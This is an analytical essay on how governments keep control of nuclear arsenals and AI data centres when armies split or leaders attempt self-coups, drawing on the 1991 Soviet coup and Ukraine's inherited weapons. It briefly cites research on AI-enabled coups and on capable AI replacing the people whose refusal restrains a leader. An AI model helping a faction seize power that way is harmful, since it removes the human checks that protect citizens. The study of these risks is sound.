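# Government control of AI compute and weapons infrastructure when a state is unstable

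## The assets, the actors and the kinds of instability

Nuclear weapons and the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems both depend on equipment concentrated in a few places. In a stable state, control of those places is rarely in question because guards, engineers and ministers all belong to one chain of command. When the armed forces split, mutiny or turn on the government, that chain breaks, and the people at the site have to decide whose orders to follow. Scholars have studied this problem for nuclear weapons since the 1970s but have barely begun to study it for AI. No faction is known to have seized a data centre that trains or runs frontier models, so any claim about such a seizure is inferred from other cases.

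Civil control means that lawful political authorities, not the armed forces, decide how the state uses force and its instruments. A faction is an armed group inside or alongside the state that acts without the lawful government's orders or against them.

### Data centres and weapons sites

AI compute means the specialised chips, kept in data centres, on which developers train and run AI models. During training, a model learns from very large amounts of data. The developer then runs the trained model, often in many copies at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms, all of which require skilled people. Compute is the only physical input of the three, so whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them, whereas data, algorithms and trained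 models are easy to copy. A trained model is essentially a file of learned numbers called the model weights.

A standard cabinet in a data centre holds four AI servers with 32 processors between them, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, and a single building can hold tens of thousands of processors. Fast network links join the processors into a cluster that works as one machine, and other links carry requests from users who may be on another continent. Any cabinet that draws more than 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling, so an older data centre cannot take over the work without being rebuilt. Electricity, water and skilled workers can also run short, according to *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a model of how states compete over AI, and a state with plenty of chips cannot use them if it lacks the power or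 water to run them.

Weapons infrastructure covers warheads, fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible), test sites, weapons laboratories and the systems that carry launch orders. The main historical work on such sites in political crises is *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013). In its opening chapter, Bruno Tertrais separates nuclear security (protection against theft, loss, sabotage and other unauthorised acts) from control of use (codes, components, procedures and communications). A depot can be well protected against theft and still have poor control of use. It can also be unclear who controls use. In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a device for sending launch orders. Some accounts say all three must agree, but Tertrais reports that most informed sources think any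 one of them is enough.

AI compute is dual-use, meaning it serves both civilian and military purposes. The overlap is closer than for many other dual-use goods, such as lorries, because one building can serve a bank in the morning and a military planning staff in the afternoon with no change of hardware. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, notes that AI chips may be housed among ordinary servers or inside sensitive military facilities, and lists the location of the largest AI data centres as a research question.

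A government can lock away a warhead, which has only one function, for decades without any citizen noticing, but a data centre is useful only while it runs. Switching it off interrupts the firms and public services that rely on it. The harm a chip can do depends on which model runs on it and what that model can reach. Clancy and Naugle compare AI to combat air power, which seems a closer match than the nuclear bomb because AI also needs a technical workforce, advances by generations, and operates from fixed places that an enemy can hit. On 1 March 2026, Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security.

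### Kinds of instability

"Instability" covers several different events, and they put different pressures on a guarded site.

- In a military coup, officers use part of the armed forces to remove the government. Pakistan went through coups in 1958, 1977 and 1999.
- In a self-coup, the leader who already holds office seizes power that the law does not give. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea attempted one in December 2024.
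- In a mutiny, soldiers rebel against their own commanders. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers led more than a thousand troops in a revolt that killed political and military leaders.
- In a civil war, parts of the armed forces or the population fight each other outright, as in Spain from 1936 to 1939.
- In a break-up, one state becomes several, and each successor may claim what stands on its soil. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991.
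- In a disputed succession, a ruler dies or leaves and it is unclear who inherits which powers. After General Zia ul-Haq's sudden death in 1988, Pakistan's new president kept the nuclear programme's secret files instead of giving them to the prime minister.

The categories overlap. The Tokyo mutiny was also an attempted coup, and *Seizing power* (Singh, 2014) classes coups that start among low-level soldiers separately, as "mutinous coups". In the Soviet Union, a failed coup in August 1991 came four months before the break-up. The distinctions are still useful because control of a site is contested differently in each case. In a civil war or a break-up, control depends largely on where the site is, because it ends up in territory that one side holds. In a coup, every site stays inside the same state, and the contest is over who may give orders to it. A disputed succession can put control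 in doubt even if no troops move.

The phrase "government control" is ambiguous in a self-coup, because the leader already in office is the one seizing power illegally. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) defines self-coups as rapid, illegal power grabs by sitting national leaders who aim to weaken the institutions that check them, and counts 147 verified cases between 1950 and 2022. The political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright, who keep a dataset of coups, wrote in an Asia Times article on the Korean case that self-coups are becoming more common. Goldsmith separates self-coups from slow takeovers by an incumbent, but the researcher Tom Davidson, speaking to Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, uses the term for slow takeovers too, and takes Venezuela's slide over many years as the best example. Sudden self-coups are harder for a site to handle, because its staff may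 have only minutes to work out what is lawful.

According to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*, Yoon declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December, the National Assembly voted unanimously just after 1 a.m. to demand its repeal, and Yoon said at about 4:30 a.m. that he would rescind it. For some three and a half hours, an officer could cite either the president's decree or parliament's unanimous vote against it. Soldiers had meanwhile tried to enter the Assembly building. If civil control meant obedience to whoever holds office, their conduct would have satisfied it. The political scientist Aurel Croissant, in OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025), describes the essence of acts like Yoon's as preventing "another branch of government from performing its constitutional duties". On that account, the civil authority was itself the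 threat, so the definition of civil control has to keep the word "lawful".

If orders must be lawful, someone in uniform has to judge which ones are. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) lists security forces' ability to refuse certain orders among the things that tie a government to its people. Davidson worries that sufficiently capable AI systems could replace the people whose refusal now restrains a leader. But a guard who can refuse an unlawful order from a president can also refuse a lawful one, and the same forces that can block a self-coup can carry out a military coup. No wording of the chain of command removes this problem, so a state can only try to ensure that the people at the site agree on which orders are valid.

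### Coups as a problem of coordination

Coups succeed even though most armies are far too large for a group of plotters to defeat. The classic explanation comes from *Coup d'État* (Luttwak, 2016), the revised edition of a handbook first published in 1968. Luttwak argues that a modern state is to some extent a machine, in that officials carry out an order if it arrives from the right source at the right level. Plotters therefore need only a "small but critical segment" of the apparatus, which they use to cut the government off from the rest. A coup differs from a revolution or a civil war because it uses neither crowds nor large-scale combat. Luttwak adds that a coup is very difficult in the best-organised states, where officials apply their own idea of a proper order.

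Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who interviewed officers from both sides of coups in Ghana, thinks that the machine picture misses how officers choose sides. Scholars had tended to see coups either as battles, which the more skilful side wins, or as a kind of election among officers. Singh's interviews fitted neither account well. Orbach (2017) reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a review of Singh's book, that most respondents said their politics had little to do with their choice. They looked for the side that was going to win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers.

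A stripped-down calculation (an illustration, not Singh's own model) shows why politics can count for so little. Suppose an officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*. Ending up on the losing side costs *L*, and standing by the government is worth *v* in itself, whoever wins. Joining the plotters has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*. Staying loyal has an expected value of *v* − *pL*. The officer does better by joining when

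*p* > 1/2 + *v*/(2*L*).

If losing means prison or death, *L* is very large and the last term is close to zero. An officer whose loyalty is worth a tenth of *L* will still change sides once the coup looks 55 per cent likely to succeed. *p* depends mainly on what the other officers do, and they are making the same guess about everyone else.

So there are two stable outcomes. The government survives if everyone expects it to, and it falls if everyone expects it to fall, even if most of them would have preferred to keep it. Davidson concludes that a tenth of an army can prevail over the rest, provided the rest do not know one another's views. Plotters care so much about broadcasting because an announcement that everyone hears, and knows everyone else has heard, can shift everyone's expectations at once. The theory also explains why most coups kill few people, since few officers will sacrifice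 their soldiers' lives for a lost cause.

The Soviet coup of August 1991 best supports Singh's argument. The plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters and the backing of the top commanders, but Yeltsin's camp persuaded the army and the public that the plotters were weak and that troops were deserting them. The plotters called off the assault on parliament because they doubted that their soldiers would obey.

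Critics have found gaps in Singh's theory. His data cover 1950 to 2000, and his case studies come almost entirely from Ghana. Orbach points out that in Tokyo in 1936, some undecided officers were leaning towards the rebels until the emperor, whom they regarded as divine, ordered the army to put the revolt down. In the terms used above, *v* had become so large that no value of *p* could outweigh it. Turkish rebels seized broadcasters in 2016, which should have helped them under the theory, but they still failed. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, adds that plotters may be believable only where the government has already lost its legitimacy. These objections narrow the theory more than they refute it. Expectations seem to decide the outcome when officers are torn or indifferent, but to matter much less when nearly all of them share a strong view of who may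 rule.

If the theory also holds for a nuclear depot or a data centre, which is again an inference, the commander of the guard and the engineer on shift have to guess the winner just as a battalion commander does, probably with worse information. A faction might also want a famous site to show that it is winning, whether or not it could operate anything there.

### From the nuclear coup to AI compute

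Lewis Dunn raised the nuclear version of the problem in a 1978 article on the "nuclear coup d'état". Most of the countries then likely to seek the bomb had experienced attempted or successful military coups. He suggested that in such countries, access to nuclear weapons could become "a sought-after source of power and bargaining ..." in domestic struggles. In a chapter of *Going Nuclear* (1987), Leonard Spector argued that nuclear weapons can change hands when control of the territory around them shifts, that a radical government could come to power and inherit them, and that preventing this would be costly and sometimes impossible. He granted that no radical government had yet inherited a nuclear arsenal, but argued that each main element of that scenario had a precedent.

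Both men wrote before the Soviet collapse. The 2013 volume used newer sources to examine what happened to the weapons during political breakdowns in France, China, the Soviet Union and Pakistan. Sokolski and Tertrais commissioned a specialist on each country. The chapters on France and Pakistan report less danger than many had believed, while those on the Soviet Union and China report troubling episodes that few people knew about. Tertrais holds that events since 1987 have proved Spector right. That is fair for weapons changing hands, as the Soviet break-up showed, but generous for the radical heir, since none of the four cases is a clear example.

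Tertrais also reports that, of nine states that built nuclear weapons, four had severe political crises that affected the security or the control of those weapons "in one way or another". That phrase covers anything from a dispute over files to a threat against a test site. The nine also leave out Israel, which the same chapter elsewhere treats as nuclear-armed; including it lowers the share from 44 to 40 per cent. Neither point much changes the conclusion that severe crises have been common among nuclear states. In the volume's cases, the government in each capital kept its weapons or got them back. Henry Sokolski warns in the preface against drawing policy prescriptions from so few and such different cases.

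The matching study of AI compute began only in the 2020s. Sastry and colleagues credit a 2018 paper by T. Hwang as one of the first on how much compute matters for governing AI, but that paper, like their own, is about how authorities might oversee developers. They define policymakers as "(ideally legitimate) authorities", and a coup puts that legitimacy in doubt. Writing on internal seizures of power followed in 2025, with *AI Behind Closed Doors*, on the systems that companies use privately before any release, and a report on AI-enabled coups by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Both are mainly about how AI would help a plotter. A narrower question is who would hold the building, the chips and the weights while the army was divided, and there is no series of past cases to count as Tertrais did.

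## What it means to control a weapon or a data centre

When people say that a government controls a weapon, they may mean that the government has the authority to give orders about it, has soldiers guarding it, could fire it, or could stop anyone else from firing it. In quiet times one government has all four kinds of control, so nobody needs to distinguish them, but when the army splits, different people can end up with different kinds.

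### Four parts of control

In Sokolski and Tertrais, Tertrais uses the US Defense Department's distinction between nuclear security and control of use. Neither category covers who the lawful government is, presumably because the department wrote them for a country where that was not in doubt. For an unstable state, it helps to extend the distinction by splitting control into four parts, although this split is an analytical device and not official doctrine.

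- Authority is the recognised right to give orders about an asset.
- Custody is physical possession of the asset or its site.
- Capacity to use means having everything needed to make the asset work, including codes, staff, power and supplies.
- Capacity to deny means being able to stop others from using the asset by locking, removing, disconnecting or destroying it.

A person can have the legal authority to use a weapon without the means to use it. Under Russia's 1993 constitution, the prime minister becomes commander in chief if the president is incapacitated. But he has no Cheget, the briefcase terminal through which a Russian leader authorises a nuclear launch, according to RealClearWorld's *Is Russia in Control of Her Nukes?* (2010). A president who expects to be incapacitated can lend him one, as Boris Yeltsin did for his heart surgery in 1996, according to Tsypkin's *Adventures of the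 "Nuclear Briefcase"* (2004). The prime minister's lack of a Cheget therefore matters most when a president dies or collapses without warning.

Someone can also have custody of a weapon or its controls without being able to use them. In November 1995, when Yeltsin had a heart attack, his chief of security illegally took the Cheget, the nuclear briefcase, and reportedly declared, "Whoever has the button has the power." Having the briefcase did not necessarily mean he could launch a weapon. A faction that captured a warhead would find it even harder to use. Bennett Ramberg, a former US State Department officer writing in the Taipei Times in 2023, rated the chance of unauthorised people capturing an intact Russian weapon and detonating it as "exceedingly low, but not zero", partly because most tactical (short-range) weapons are unassembled and have coded locks.

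A person can have the capacity to use a weapon or a data centre without the authority to do so. Tertrais reports that British missile submarine commanders can technically launch without outside input, although they have no right to do so on their own. The capacity to use doesn't always require custody either, since an engineer on another continent can run a cluster of AI chips for as long as somebody keeps the power on. An electricity company has the capacity to deny use of a data centre because it can cut the power, even if it doesn't own, guard or know how to operate the data centre.

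### The Soviet coup of August 1991

On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials isolated President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday house at Foros in Crimea. The plotters included the vice-president, the prime minister, the defence minister and the chairman of the KGB, the Soviet security service. They called themselves the Emergency Committee and announced the next morning that they were in charge.

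In the Soviet Union, as in Russia now, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each had a Cheget terminal. Nikolai Sokov, who wrote the Soviet chapter in Sokolski and Tertrais, says that only the president's could raise the alert level and, once the early-warning system had registered an attack, release the launch order. The other two terminals let their holders confer with him. Those terminals gained the same powers as his only if the alert level had already been raised and his terminal had been out of contact for an extended period.

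A Cheget cannot launch a missile by itself. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*, an article from the year after the coup, distinguishes "authorizing" controls, which communicate that a strike has been approved, from "enabling" controls, the codes further down the chain that physically allow missiles to launch. It likens them to legal ownership and possession, respectively. An unnamed Western analyst told the paper that most Soviet systems could be enabled without authorisation. If so, the generals were able to use most of these weapons without the president.

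At 4:32 p.m. on 18 August, every line went dead in the guesthouse where three officers were minding Gorbachev's Cheget. Testimony translated by Tsypkin describes what followed. General Valentin Varennikov, who commanded the ground forces and had joined the plot, told the officer in charge that the lines were meant to be off and would stay off for 24 hours. In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who was responsible for the system, learned of the failure shortly after five and, according to The Moscow Times, went home as usual. In the morning a duty officer told him that a rock slide had cut the cable. Boldyrev had already heard about the Emergency Committee on the radio and drew his own conclusions. The general staff then ordered the officers to return to Moscow, and they flew back that evening with the terminal, its memory erased.

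Gorbachev was without his nuclear briefcase for about 73 hours, by Sokov's count. The Moscow Times reports that he got it back only when he returned to Moscow in the early hours of 22 August 1991, which would mean he was without it for more than 79 hours.

It is harder to establish what the plotters had. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov was one of them, so they had his Cheget, and they had Gorbachev's once it reached the ministry. The third belonged to the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseev, and accounts differ on whether he supported the coup. Tsypkin counts him as a supporter. *Crisis in the Kremlin* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) did too, but the newspaper printed a correction the next day saying that this had not been established, and Gorbachev said that Moiseev had not backed the plot. Tertrais states that the plotters had all three Chegets at some point, which seems to depend on counting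 Moiseev among them.

It is also unclear whether the other two Chegets still worked. Sokov thinks they took on full powers once the president's terminal went offline, but Boldyrev testified that the whole system stops without that terminal. Tsypkin reports that operators in Moscow deactivated the other two. Moiseev told an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes and made all three useless, but he said this after the coup had failed, when he had good reason to claim it.

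Sokov's best evidence is that somebody raised the alert level on the morning of 19 August. Missile submarines of the Northern Fleet went on alert. According to one unnamed witness, a navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk in the far east, specialists there loaded nuclear weapons onto aircraft for the first time the navigator could remember. Even if this account is accurate, it shows only that orders could reach nuclear units without Gorbachev, not that the orders went through a Cheget or that the same units would have obeyed an order to launch.

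The plotters also had opponents inside the nuclear forces. The commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force reportedly agreed to stop them from sending commands to the strategic (long-range) forces, and Tertrais writes that they cut the plotters off from the command network. The rocket commander also lowered the alert level of his mobile missiles, allegedly to reassure Washington, although the analyst Peter Pry argues that he brought them back to base so that officers could watch the crews. Sokov is more doubtful about what these commanders could achieve. The head of the air force, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, openly refused to follow the plotters, but the aircraft at Khabarovsk were under his command. The two accounts are compatible if the commanders agreed later that day, or if their agreement covered only launches by the long-range forces, but neither Tertrais nor Tsypkin says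 when they agreed.

Of the four parts of control, Gorbachev kept authority throughout but lost the other three. The plotters claimed authority through Vice-President Gennady Yanaev, who as legal successor was entitled to a backup Cheget, but there is no evidence that he got one. Tsypkin's explanation is that the military didn't want to hand the symbol of state power to a man who was visibly drunk and might be about to lose, which fits Singh's account of officers trying to guess which side would win. Custody of the warheads hardly changed, and their regular custodian, the defence ministry's 12th Main Directorate, apparently kept taking orders from the ministry. Most of the struggle was over capacity to deny. The KGB had this capacity over Gorbachev because it ran his telephones and bodyguards, and the service commanders reportedly had it over the plotters.

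Sokov reckons that the KGB chairman, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff only had to act together to move control of the arsenal away from the president. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told the Los Angeles Times that experts usually worried about losing weapons from below, to terrorists or a mad battery commander, but this time control was lost at the top. According to the National Security Archive (2021), the US senator Sam Nunn met Gorbachev in Moscow on 2 September, concerned about the command of Soviet nuclear weapons, and was not reassured. In the following months, the authorities moved the leaders' bodyguards and then government communications out of the KGB and into agencies that answered to the president. As far as is known, they did not change the launch system itself. Making the institutional changes first was sensible if Tsypkin is right that the weakness was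 political and not technical.

### Ukraine's inherited weapons

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, newly independent Ukraine had more than 4,500 nuclear weapons on its territory, the third-largest arsenal in the world. The fullest history of what followed is Mariana Budjeryn's *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022). In *The Disintegration of the USSR* (2025), Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues discuss the book with Budjeryn, who withdraws one of its claims about custody in her reply.

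Several governments formally shared authority. The new states put the strategic forces under a joint command of the Commonwealth of Independent States, the loose association that succeeded the Soviet Union. Yeltsin inherited Gorbachev's Cheget, on the understanding that he would consult the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan over a special conference telephone before using nuclear weapons. They could object during the call but, Sokov writes, had no means of stopping him, even if the missiles were in their own countries.

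Meanwhile, officers were choosing which state to serve. Members of the joint forces should have sworn allegiance to the Commonwealth, but Shaposhnikov, by now their commander, ordered all troops in Russia to swear allegiance to Russia. His headquarters also sent the cable to Ukraine, supposedly by mistake. Tertrais dates this mistake to the spring of 1991, but Sokov's date of early 1992 must be right, because in spring 1991 Ukraine was still a Soviet republic and the joint command did not exist. On 5 April 1992, possibly in response, President Leonid Kravchuk placed all strategic forces in Ukraine under his defence ministry's administrative command. About half the officers of one heavy bomber division had already sworn allegiance to Ukraine in February, and its commander said he had refused an order to move his aircraft to Russia. By the end of April, according to Sokov, officers in all the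 strategic units had taken the Ukrainian oath.

The units that stored the warheads took longer to switch their allegiance to Ukraine. Two of them, at air bases, did so in May 1992, and the rest had followed by 1993. Budjeryn wrote in her book that the three central storage sites stayed under Moscow's control. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, objected that Ukrainian officials had told him otherwise in 1993 and that retired Russian officers had later confirmed their account. Budjeryn accepts the correction, citing the memoir of a general who commanded a missile division in Ukraine. Some dates still don't fit, since her book says the senior missile commanders didn't take the oath until February 1994, and Pifer admits that he can't explain the discrepancy. But both now agree that Ukraine had custody of the warheads.

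Ukraine could not use the nuclear weapons on its territory, because only Yeltsin had the briefcase and the authorisation code. According to an official American history quoted by the Cato Institute, the preplanned launch codes were in the rocket army's command centres in Ukraine, while the authority to launch stayed in Moscow. So Ukrainian officers may well have had the codes close by but been unable to use them without a message from Russia.

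In late 1991, the Ukrainian military studied whether it could take control of the weapons and whether they would deter Russia. Sokov reports that the findings on deterrence were discouraging, because the strategic missiles were built for such long ranges that they could hit nothing nearer than the Urals, which left Moscow out of reach, and all of them were aimed at the United States. The findings on taking control were more encouraging, and Russian rocket-force experts thought Ukraine could do it in nine months. An institute in Kharkiv reportedly worked on the problem until about the end of 1992. Robin Möser, another contributor to the forum, says that Ukraine never attempted to get operational control, which is hard to reconcile with Sokov's account. But Sokov's evidence is partly hearsay, and research at one institute doesn't show that the government had decided to seek control.

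The study still advised against keeping the weapons, because Ukraine would have had to maintain them and eventually make replacements. Budjeryn stresses that Ukraine could neither enrich uranium nor separate plutonium, and never got beyond a feasibility study for an enrichment plant. Whether a state has the capacity to use its weapons therefore depends on the period in question. Ukraine might have been able to fire the weapons within nine months, but keeping them working for decades would have required an industry it could not afford.

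Kravchuk also wanted the power to stop a launch from Ukrainian soil. He asked specialists for a "blocking button", but they could not build one. Instead he got a spoken code, shared with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile army in Ukraine and was not to carry out an order from Moscow without it. Ukrainian officials described this to American diplomats as a requirement for Kravchuk's consent and seemed confident in it, but it was weaker than they believed. Budjeryn calls it a procedural veto that rested entirely on Mikhtyuk's loyalty, and no crisis ever tested it. In 1991 the arms control expert Bruce Blair told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviet system let leaders fire many of the newest missiles by remote command, bypassing everyone in between. If that was true of the missiles in Ukraine, Moscow could have launched them even if Mikhtyuk refused.

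Moscow was better placed to deny Ukraine the use of the weapons. Before the storage units changed allegiance, the 12th Main Directorate had the targeting data removed from cruise missile warheads. When Ukraine suspended the transfer of its tactical weapons to Russia in early 1992, Russian officials threatened to destroy them where they were. Kravchuk had ordered the suspension, but Polina Sinovets, following Budjeryn, writes that Ukraine's defence ministry, then heavily under Russian influence, resumed the transfers without the consent of civilian leaders. The last tactical weapons left in May 1992. Kravchuk's legal authority over the ministry and the weapons' presence on Ukrainian territory were not enough to keep the transfers suspended.

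Ukraine could not use the strategic warheads in its custody, but they still gave it bargaining power. Under an agreement of January 1994, it gave them up in return for reactor fuel, American money for dismantling missiles and bombers, and security assurances. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia broke the assurances in 2014 and again in 2022.

### A data centre held by soldiers

Everything said about the following hypothetical case is inference. Suppose an army has split and a rebel battalion occupies a large AI data centre owned by a private company. The company's head office, outside the rebels' reach, holds the credentials, which are the passwords and cryptographic keys needed to start work on the machines and read encrypted files. A separate utility supplies the electricity. The country's highest court has ruled that the elected government is still the lawful one.

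| Part of control | Who has it | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The elected government, with the company keeping its rights as owner | A contrary ruling, or a general belief that the rebels have won |
| Custody | The battalion | Retreat, defection or a negotiated handover |
| Capacity to use | Nobody in full: the battalion has the machines, the company the credentials and the utility the power | Company, engineers and utility all working for the same side |
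| Capacity to deny | The battalion, the company and the utility, each separately | Very little while they remain independent of one another |

The last two rows differ so much because using the data centre requires every input at once, so withholding any one of them is enough to deny its use. Suppose the battalion needs help from the company, its local engineers and the utility, and each has a 70 per cent chance of cooperating (an invented figure). If they decide independently, the chance that all three cooperate is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. But they probably wouldn't decide independently. If each is watching to see who will win, as Singh's officers did, they will tend to make the same choice, and the chance could rise to as much as 70 per cent. Splitting the inputs among several holders therefore protects the site much less when they all fear the same people.

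The battalion is in roughly Ukraine's position in 1992, holding the asset while others hold the codes. It is less prepared than Ukraine's missile officers, who had trained on their weapons, because an infantry battalion knows nothing about running AI models. But some of the company's engineers may be inside the building under guard, which could give the battalion an advantage over Ukraine, which had no hold over anyone in Moscow. If those engineers have working credentials, holding the site starts to give the battalion the ability to use it. How much it can do depends on what the company lets local staff do without head office, which the company has to decide before any crisis.

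The court has no troops, but its ruling could still matter more here than the law did at Foros. There, everyone between Gorbachev and his arsenal belonged to the armed forces or the KGB. At the data centre, civilians control most of what the battalion still needs. A company or utility has assets and contracts it could lose by defying a court, and lawyers to advise it of that risk. The ruling helps the government only while those civilians expect the government to survive.

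If the president who sent the soldiers is carrying out a self-coup and the court has ruled against him, the battalion still has the building and the company still has the credentials. But the order to cooperate now comes from the head of state through the usual ministry, and the company has to decide whether it is lawful. Yoon's martial law lasted about six hours from declaration to withdrawal, so a company whose lawyers needed a day to answer would have decided after it was over.

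## How governments secure weapons against their own armed forces

Nuclear states decide long before any crisis who will store the warheads, who will hold the codes and when officers in the field will get both. Each choice reduces one danger but increases another.

### The always/never dilemma

Leaders want nuclear weapons that always work when lawfully ordered and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. In *Beyond the Rubicon*, a dissertation on the smaller nuclear powers, Arceneaux (2019) argues that anything a state does to make its weapons more reliable weakens the safeguards against misuse, and that stronger safeguards make the weapons easier for an enemy to destroy.

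The main threat to the "always" requirement is an enemy's first strike, which could destroy the warheads, or kill the leaders and cut the lines they would use to order a reply. A state can protect itself by dispersing its weapons, keeping them assembled and letting local commanders fire if they lose contact. The threats to the "never" requirement are accidents and officers who act without orders, perhaps because enemy troops are about to overrun them. To guard against these, a state can do the opposite: store its weapons centrally, keep them disassembled and hold the codes in the capital.

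A crisis sharpens the conflict, as a simple formula can show (it is an illustration and comes from no source). Suppose that dispersing the weapons would save the government a loss of *S* if an enemy struck, but would cost it an extra loss of *F* if a faction tried to seize them. If the probabilities of those events are *e* and *f*, dispersal is the better choice when

*eS* > *fF*.

In quiet times, both sides of the inequality are tiny, so a wrong choice adds little risk. If a war scare coincides with a split in the army and both probabilities rise tenfold, the better choice stays the same but carries ten times the risk.

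One event can also raise both probabilities. In Sokolski and Tertrais, Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan give the example of a militant group in Pakistan attacking India. Pakistan's army, expecting India to retaliate, might move its warheads from guarded bases into the field, where militants could steal them more easily.

### Three types of command system

Scholars used to sort command systems into assertive ones, in which political leaders keep tight control of the weapons, and delegative ones, in which military commanders can use them on their own. Arceneaux's later article, *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, objects that every state must eventually hand its weapons to soldiers if it is going to fire them. It therefore classifies systems by when the handover happens, which adds a third type, conditional control.

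| Type | When field officers gain the ability to fire | Weapons in peacetime | Main danger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative | Before any crisis | Assembled, with few or no locks | Accident or unauthorised use | United Kingdom |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis | In parts, stored close together | Unintended escalation | Pakistan |
| Assertive | Late in a crisis | In parts, stored far apart, with strict locks | An enemy strike on the leadership | India |

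The riskiest step in conditional control, putting warheads onto missiles, comes when both sides are most likely to misread each other. The enemy sees this and may think an attack is coming, while political leaders lose much of their hold over the weapons.

Arceneaux explains a state's choice with three questions. The first is whether the state has a stronger conventional enemy nearby. Such a state may want to threaten early nuclear use, which requires commanders who can carry it out. The second is whether its rulers face threats at home, such as a coup or a rebellion. Such rulers want central control, partly to keep the weapons safe and partly to deny rivals a symbol of power. A state with only the foreign threat delegates, a state with only the domestic threat asserts control, and a state with both adopts the conditional system. If a state faces neither threat, the outcome depends on the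 third question, which is how much independence its armed forces already have.

By Arceneaux's count, his theory correctly predicts nine cases out of ten, which is a good score, but ten cases are few and some of the coding is open to argument. For example, China defeated India in 1962 and still disputes their border, but Arceneaux judges that the mountains keep China from being a mortal threat to India in a conventional war. If he had judged otherwise, his theory would have wrongly predicted that India delegates.

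### Locks, paired officers and divided storage

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code held elsewhere. According to Tertrais, the United States developed PALs after a congressional committee discovered in 1960 that one 18-year-old sentry with a carbine was the only protection for its nuclear weapons in Europe. PALs spread slowly, and in the early 1980s about half of the American weapons in Europe still had old four-digit combination locks. Until 1998, Britain kept a type of bomb that was armed by turning a bicycle lock key. In France, Charles de Gaulle trusted commanders to recognise his voice.

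Permissive action links (PALs) ease the always/never dilemma because they let troops hold a weapon without being able to use it. A government can leave locked warheads with its troops well into a crisis and still decide whether anyone fires them. But if an enemy kills the people who hold the codes, the weapons may be useless. Pauly and Sagan add that even the best PALs only delay someone who has the weapon, and a lock can't stop a general staff that holds the codes. Researchers have proposed comparable locks for AI chips.

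A two-person rule requires two people to act together at each critical step. It works well against a lone fanatic, because a randomly chosen partner is unlikely to share his aims. It protects much less in a mutiny, because officers of the same unit tend to take the same side. The company and the utility at an occupied data centre might also take the same side. States vet officers to try to reduce the number who are unreliable. Pakistan reviews the associates, politics, finances and mental health of its nuclear personnel every two years.

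A state can also store warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, so that no single unit has a complete weapon. India went further and divided the warheads too. Until at least the mid-2000s, according to Arceneaux, its atomic energy department kept the fissile cores and its defence research organisation kept the triggers and detonators. The armed forces had the missiles and aircraft but no direct access to the warhead parts, so mutineers at an air base would have had no nuclear weapons to load. The prime minister must still approve four steps: arming the weapons, dispersing them, joining them to missiles or aircraft, and releasing them to the military.

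Arun Prakash, a retired Indian admiral, told Arceneaux that politicians feared giving the armed forces leverage against civilian authority. Divided storage causes delay and leaves officers knowing little about the weapons they may have to use. It is also becoming harder to maintain, because India is adopting missiles that come in sealed canisters with their warheads already attached, and its submarines carry only missiles of this kind. India has to rely on codes and procedures to control these weapons.

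Feaver sums up the pessimists' view of all such devices as "Wetware trumps software, which trumps hardware", where wetware means people. A lock works only if there is a sound procedure for handling its code and officers follow it. Divided storage is somewhat more secure than the other methods because a faction would have to win over several organisations, not just several people, but it fails if those organisations all obey the same general.

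### China's 22 Base

China has a separate military organisation, 22 Base, to look after its nuclear warheads. Mark Stokes, who wrote the Chinese chapter in Sokolski and Tertrais, traces it to China's first nuclear device in 1964. For the next 15 years, 22 Base answered to a defence science commission. During that time the Second Artillery, the force that would have fired the missiles, had no peacetime control over the warheads. In 1979 the leadership placed 22 Base under the Second Artillery but kept warhead storage separate from missile operations within that force.

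As Stokes described the system in 2013, most warheads were in a central complex in the mountains of Shaanxi province. Each of the six missile bases had its own small store, which rarely held more than a handful of warheads for long. A special transport regiment of 22 Base moved warheads between the complex and the missile bases. Crews attached them to missiles only when the leadership raised the alert level, or perhaps occasionally for training.

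China's Second Artillery took its orders directly from the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces, and not from the general staff. Because most warheads were stored apart from the launchers, a rebellious missile commander would have had at most a few warheads, and a rebellious storage unit would have had no way to fire the ones it held. To use the arsenal on any scale, plotters would have needed the storage units, the transport regiment and the missile brigades on their side at once.

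Stokes suggests that the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966 and split the nuclear programme into factions, "may have" taught China's leaders to value security over readiness. They moved the main weapons store to Shaanxi soon after violence near the original site, but they had already surveyed the new location in 1958, and by 1969 they also feared a Soviet attack.

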